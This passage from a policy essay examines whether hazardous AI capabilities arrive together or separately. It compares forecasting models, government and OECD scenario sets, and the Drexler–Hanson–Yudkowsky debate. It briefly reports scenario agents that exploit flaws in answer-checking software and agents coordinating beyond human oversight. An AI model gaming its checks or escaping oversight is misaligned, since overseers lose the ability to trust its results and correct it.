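A capability therefore arrives if its own number is greater than the shared number with its sign reversed. The reversed number behaves like a fifth draw from the same bell curve, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the five. All four capabilities arrive if it is the lowest and none arrive if it is the highest, each of which happens one time in five.

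| Capabilities that arrive by 2030 | Independent | Shared factor, correlation 0.5 | Fully bundled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25% | 20% | 50% |
| One | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| Two | 37.5% | 20% | 0% |
| Three | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| All four | 6.25% | 20% | 50% |

An average of two capabilities arrive in every column, so bundling doesn't change the expected number, but it raises the chance that all or none arrive. That matters to a government that plans to wait for the first hazardous capability before preparing for the rest. The chance that some but not all have arrived by 2030 is 87.5% if they are independent, 60% with the shared factor and zero if they are fully bundled. Bundling also raises the chance that, if one particular capability has arrived by 2030, the other three have too. That chance is 12.5% if they are independent, 40% with the shared factor and 100% if they are fully bundled.

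The 0.5 in this example is a correlation across possible futures. The correlation of about 0.7 between benchmark scores is not a substitute for it, because that correlation is measured across existing models. A long chip shortage could delay all four capabilities even if none of them helped any other, so their arrival dates can be correlated whether bundling is contingent or deep.

Fully bundled capabilities can still arrive one at a time if some are harder than others. Suppose four capabilities depend on a single measure of progress but have different thresholds, which give them a 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% chance of arriving by 2030. The chance that all four arrive by then is 10%, compared with about 2% if they were independent, and the chance that at least one arrives is 90%, compared with about 98%. When they are bundled, they always arrive in order of difficulty, so the arrival of the easiest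 is always the first warning.

### Ranking tasks on one scale

Some economic models of AI rank tasks in this way. An influential example is Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), where "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to all of it. Davidson ranks tasks by the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do them. Effective compute is the amount of calculation adjusted for better algorithms, so it doubles if developers use twice as many chips or find a method that is twice as efficient.

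The length of takeoff then depends on how far apart the tasks are and how fast effective compute grows:

years = (orders of magnitude between the first and last tasks) / (orders of magnitude gained per year)

In an invented example, the first tasks need 10³⁰ operations and the last need 10³⁴, a gap of four orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. If AI starts to speed up research after two years and growth rises to a hundredfold a year, takeoff lasts three years.

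*GATE* (2025), a later model of automation and the economy, has a similar structure. By default, it sets the requirement for automating every task at about 10³⁶·⁵ effective operations, with a plausible range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹. A second setting fixes how far below that level the easiest task not yet automated lies. Because this setting is relative to the first, a higher requirement for full automation also delays the easier tasks. Uncertainty about the total therefore moves every domain earlier or later together, as the shared number does in the first example.

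*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) ranks small "atomistic" tasks by complexity and uses a single index for the most complex task that AI can automate. Each job contains many of these tasks, so AI could do part of a chemist's job well before it could do the rest. But in this model, AI that can do a task at one level of complexity can also do every simpler one.

Real models' abilities are too uneven to follow this rule if complexity means difficulty for people. A modeller could define complexity as difficulty for AI, and the ranking would then fit today's systems by definition, but it might not fit later ones. If developers choose which skills to pay for, AI could learn driving before chemistry in one future and after it in another, and a single scale can't represent both orders.

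What happens if one domain lags depends on whether AI research needs it. In the invented example, suppose that driving requires 10³⁶ operations rather than 10³⁴. Full automation then takes two more years at tenfold growth, but the other tasks keep their dates, because AI researchers don't need a model that can drive. A lag in a skill that research does need can slow everything. If AI does 90% of research work 100 times faster but people still do the other 10% at their usual speed, research as a whole speeds up by

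1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 100) ≈ 9.2

or about nine times. A forecaster who assumed that the remaining 10% would soon follow would expect progress about ten times faster than that.

### From coding to everything else

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, starts from one skill, software engineering. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates that skill. Much of AI research is software engineering, so the Automated Coder would speed up work on its successors. A later milestone is AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the group's estimate that getting from the first milestone to this one takes 1.5 years if a company keeps its usual allocation of compute and faces no regulation.

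This forecast doesn't require coding skill to transfer directly to chemistry, because a model could learn nothing about molecules from writing software and still help researchers build a better chemistry model. Coding ability would then improve chemistry ability through the research process, which is compatible with the contingent explanation of bundling. However, faster coding doesn't remove every delay. If predicting reactions requires two years of new laboratory results, an AI that writes programs 100 times faster may still have to wait for most of them.

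A lag in coding would delay the start of the sequence. A lag in research judgement, such as choosing which experiments to run, would lengthen the 1.5 years, because the coder would finish its programs and wait for people to decide what to try next. A lag in driving would do neither, but it could postpone the final milestone if driving counts as a cognitive task. The word "virtually" allows some exceptions, so driving might be exempt. The same AI might have surpassed every human hacker a year before the final milestone, so that milestone's date is a poor guide to when a particular hazard will appear.

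*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* studies policies for slowing development using an index of AI progress that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at expert-dominating AI. A score of 0.5 could describe a system that is halfway between those points in every domain, or one that has reached the upper point in hacking and barely progressed in chemistry. A rule that capped the index at 0.6 would allow both, although the second system might already need strict controls on cyberattacks.

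### Two editions of the UK Government's scenarios

Policymakers use narrative scenarios more often than equations. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has produced two similarly named sets for 2030. It wrote the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) in 2023, dated it January 2024 and published it in 2025. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) followed in June 2026.

The first edition has five scales, including one for capability that uses a single number to cover breadth, independence, physical skill and self-improvement. At the low end, AI improves gradually at specific tasks and acts only when a person prompts it. At the high end is an early form of artificial general intelligence that sets its own goals, acts in the physical world and improves itself.

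One scenario in that edition, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", doesn't fit the scale well. In it, technology firms control capable but narrow systems, which businesses use to automate jobs. GO-Science gave it 4 out of 5 for capability, so its researchers could imagine AI that was powerful without being general. Its closest successor in the new edition is "Transformation Economy", where AI can automate most tasks that a remote worker could do. The change from narrow to general systems removed the set's only scenario built around specialist AI, but GO-Science's list of differences mentions only a higher adoption score.

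The new edition has three capability trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. AI skills are uneven in all three. Even in the slow trajectory, AI outperforms experts at software engineering and cybersecurity, while robots do only repetitive work in controlled places such as factories. Teams of agents can already plan, delegate and check one another's work. In the fastest trajectory, agents coordinate beyond direct human oversight and robots handle complex work in many industries.

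Skill levels differ within each trajectory, but every skill improves from one trajectory to the next. None of the five scenarios combines expert hacking with poor coordination, or excellent robots with mediocre science. GO-Science's own evidence would support such combinations. GO-Science notes that gains in mathematics and coding may not transfer to tasks that are hard to check, and expects roughly human-level AI to appear in some strategic domains before others.

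### The OECD's scenarios by capability

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) separates the domains more clearly. The paper, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has four main scenarios: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD presents them as a baseline for analysing future developments and their effects.

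The researchers score AI from 1 to 5 on nine indicators, where 5 is roughly human level. In the main scenarios, they assume that the relative rates of progress on different capabilities stay close to current trends. They add variants in which some capabilities lead or lag. The table compares the "progress continues" scenario with two of its variants. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical.

| Indicator | Late 2024 | Progress continues | Forgetful AI | Digital-only AI |
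|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Creativity | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

These variants also contain assumptions about bundling. In "Forgetful AI", poor memory also lowers social interaction and problem solving, because a system that can't remember people or context will struggle with both. In "Digital-only AI", weak physical skills come with slower progress in vision. Hobbs and colleagues treat some capabilities as necessary for others, but allow language and robotics to advance at different rates.

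They also extend METR's trends in 50% time horizons, separately for each domain.

| Domain | Progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days |
| Challenging mathematics | 3 hours | 17 days | More than a month |
| Using a computer | 3 minutes | 3 hours | More than a month |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days |
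| Driving | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |

If progress stalls, AI can complete software tasks 80 times as long as the computer-use tasks it can complete. If progress continues, computer use overtakes software engineering, because the researchers extend each domain's own trend. Driving changes much less. This usefully corrects models in which the domains always keep the same order.

But one setting still controls every domain. When progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer in all of them, and when it stalls, every domain stops at twice its current level. The main scenarios don't include a future in which software continues on trend while driving stalls.

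Different domains may already be following different scenarios. In the stalled scenario, AI completes four-hour software tasks in 2030. GO-Science cites a METR estimate of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. Software engineering has therefore already moved beyond the stalled scenario, which relied on evidence up to October 2025. That doesn't tell us which scenario fits driving, and a planner who moved every domain to a faster scenario would be guessing about the rest.

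The nine indicators also don't match the hazards that many planners worry about. Driving depends on vision and robotic intelligence, and coordination depends on social interaction. Neither hacking nor chemistry has its own indicator. A model could improve sharply at finding software flaws without a clear change in its problem-solving score.

### Speed and generality in the CFG scenarios

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, explicitly ties the speed of AI progress to generality. It sorts five scenarios by two questions. The first is whether automated research drives rapid progress towards general-purpose agents or progress levels off and gives way to narrower systems. The second is whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings.

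The slowest scenario, "Plateau", explains why slow progress is linked to narrow systems. Developers rely on reinforcement learning, but every domain needs its own software to check the answers, and agents often learn to exploit flaws in that software instead of mastering the task. Skills don't generalise, so each advance costs a lot and progress slows. Specialised agents help accountants and game developers, while general ones lose track of long tasks. This resembles the contingent explanation of bundling, with slow progress as a consequence.

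GO-Science's slow trajectory, by contrast, still includes an AI that works about as well as a competent human assistant on clearly defined tasks. Two officials using different scenario sets could therefore both plan for "slow AI progress" while one prepares for a broad but limited assistant and the other for a collection of specialist tools.

CFG's underlying method covers more than speed and concentration. CFG started with 25 parameters and chose nine that it considered important and reasonably independent of one another. These yes-or-no parameters include whether agents can reliably do ordinary cognitive work and whether AI makes AI research at least three times faster, but none measures generality.

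One of CFG's parameters is whether safeguards are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse, and it covers cyberattacks, bioterrorism and political persuasion together. A "yes" means that all three are under control, so a "no" doesn't show which safeguard failed. In CFG's stories, however, the hazards can arrive separately. In one ending of "Plateau", cybercrime rises but AI never produces a novel bioweapon, partly because specialised biological models still can't simulate particular viral mutations. In the other, a research group removes the safeguards from a freely available model, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

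### Should speed and generality vary separately?

Combining speed and generality in one setting keeps the number of scenarios down, which is useful because policymakers can't prepare separately for hundreds of them. Nine yes-or-no parameters produce 512 possible futures, and a tenth would double that to 1,024. GO-Science's first edition had only five scales, but using just the two extremes of each still gave 32 combinations. Its researchers cut these to 13 and asked experts to vote for the best five.

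General ability and fast progress may also be causally linked. Fast progress may require general ability, because an AI can't take over research just by writing good code. GO-Science thinks full automation will probably require original insight and skill at tasks that are hard to check. If so, a future with extremely fast progress and only narrow systems is unlikely. Conversely, if skills transfer easily, developers could improve many of them at once, which would speed up progress.

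Rapid progress and broad capability can occur separately. AI might quickly become superhuman at programming and hacking, where software can check the results, and remain poor at laboratory work and driving. The recent jump in OpenAI's cyber scores while most of its biology scores barely moved is a small example. AI could also become broad and then improve slowly, with one cheap model spending ten years doing most office work at the level of a new employee. The first scenario would make work on network security urgent. The second would disrupt jobs without necessarily creating a sudden new hazard.

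Scenario builders should vary speed and generality separately when a policy depends on which capability comes first. They could set one overall rate of progress and then move a single domain ahead or behind, much as Hobbs and colleagues do in their variants, without writing a full story for every combination. For security planning, the domains should explicitly include hacking and chemistry. For a policy that depends mainly on total investment in AI, the overall rate alone may be enough.

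None of the three organisations assigns probabilities to its scenarios, so readers can't calculate how likely the capabilities are to arrive together, as in the example with four hazards. A set of scenarios in which all domains advance together can still make bundled outcomes seem like the only plausible ones, because readers never see the alternatives.

### Many services or one agent?

Researchers debated these assumptions before modern language models existed. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, challenged the idea that very advanced AI would be a single agent pursuing its own long-term goals. He expected people to build many AI services instead, each for a limited task. One service might design a circuit, another test it and a third write the instructions for making it.

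Drexler called the result "comprehensive AI services". The services would be comprehensive because they would include developing new services. A company that needed a system to plan chemical syntheses could use existing AI to gather data, choose a design and train the system. The whole collection could do anything that people can, while each part did only its own job. AI could also speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself.

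Hazards would arrive more separately in this world, since somebody has to build each dangerous service. But if the service that develops new services suddenly became much better, developers could produce a hacking service and a chemistry service in the same month. The development service would then have the same role as the shared number in the opening example, even though no single product could do both jobs.

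The economist Robin Hanson approached the question through the "lumpiness" of progress, meaning how much of it comes in a few large steps. In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that innovation usually comes from many small improvements by many organisations. He expected AI to need a large stock of separate tools and knowledge, which no single project could build far ahead of everyone else. He again treated lumpiness as the central issue when he discussed Drexler's AI services in 2019.

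Lumpiness affects how much warning people get. Suppose a capability needs 100 independent advances in sequence, each taking a month on average with a standard deviation of a month. The total averages 100 months with a standard deviation of only 10, so forecasters can anticipate it. If the same capability needs one breakthrough, and the average wait and standard deviation are both 100 months, it could come next year or in twenty years.

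A large advance in capability can be narrow. AlphaFold greatly improved protein structure prediction, but its approach doesn't carry over easily to sciences with much less data. Making models larger has improved many skills together, but more steadily. All four hazards would arrive without warning only if an advance were both large and broad.

Yudkowsky thought one AI could suddenly pull ahead. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have a broadly similar design, yet humans can farm, do mathematics and fly to the Moon. Evolution didn't select for each of those skills separately, which suggests that a modest change in general ability can open up many domains. Hanson replied that much of the human advantage came from culture, which let people accumulate and share small discoveries over thousands of years. On that view, the comparison with chimpanzees gives little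 support to Yudkowsky's claim.

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which preceded Drexler's report, argued that a general agent would outperform a collection of limited tools even if both were possible. An agent can choose which experiments to run and learn from the results, while a tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it. A company that let its AI act would therefore move faster than one that kept a person in the loop. A single agent also avoids some of the losses from passing work between systems. Drexler's supporters could answer that companies want control and predictable costs, and that a service with a fixed task and budget is easier to test.

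Developments since 2019 support parts of both positions. The leading language models are much more general than specialist services, which favours those who expected one system to cover many tasks. But companies sell that generality in limited pieces. They route requests to different models, restrict agents' tools and split jobs among subagents, and they can use the same weights to power thousands of narrow services.

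The hazards depend more on whether services share weights than on whether they look like one agent. If a translation service and a security service run on the same general model, someone who steals the translator's model may also get hacking ability, unless the developer kept that ability out of the weights. The thief would get only a translator if each service had its own specialist model. Drexler could therefore be right about how people use AI and still underestimate how many hazards one leak could release.

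### One number for many hazards

Some laws use a single number as a proxy for many capabilities. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The case for this rule is that developers can estimate compute before training begins, it is hard to disguise, and models trained with more of it tend to be better at many things, including some dangerous ones. Regulators can therefore single out a model before anyone has tested it for each hazard. But they can't tell from compute which hazards a model has. Two models could use the same amount, one trained on text about dangerous biology and the other on data without it. A small specialist model could be dangerous in one field and stay far below the threshold. The threshold also becomes outdated as methods improve. Hobbs and colleagues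 cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁵ model two years later with an eighth of the compute, 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The Act partly allows for these problems, since a developer can contest the presumption and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. Compute is a sensible way to decide which models to examine first, but regulators still need separate tests for hacking, chemistry and other hazards.
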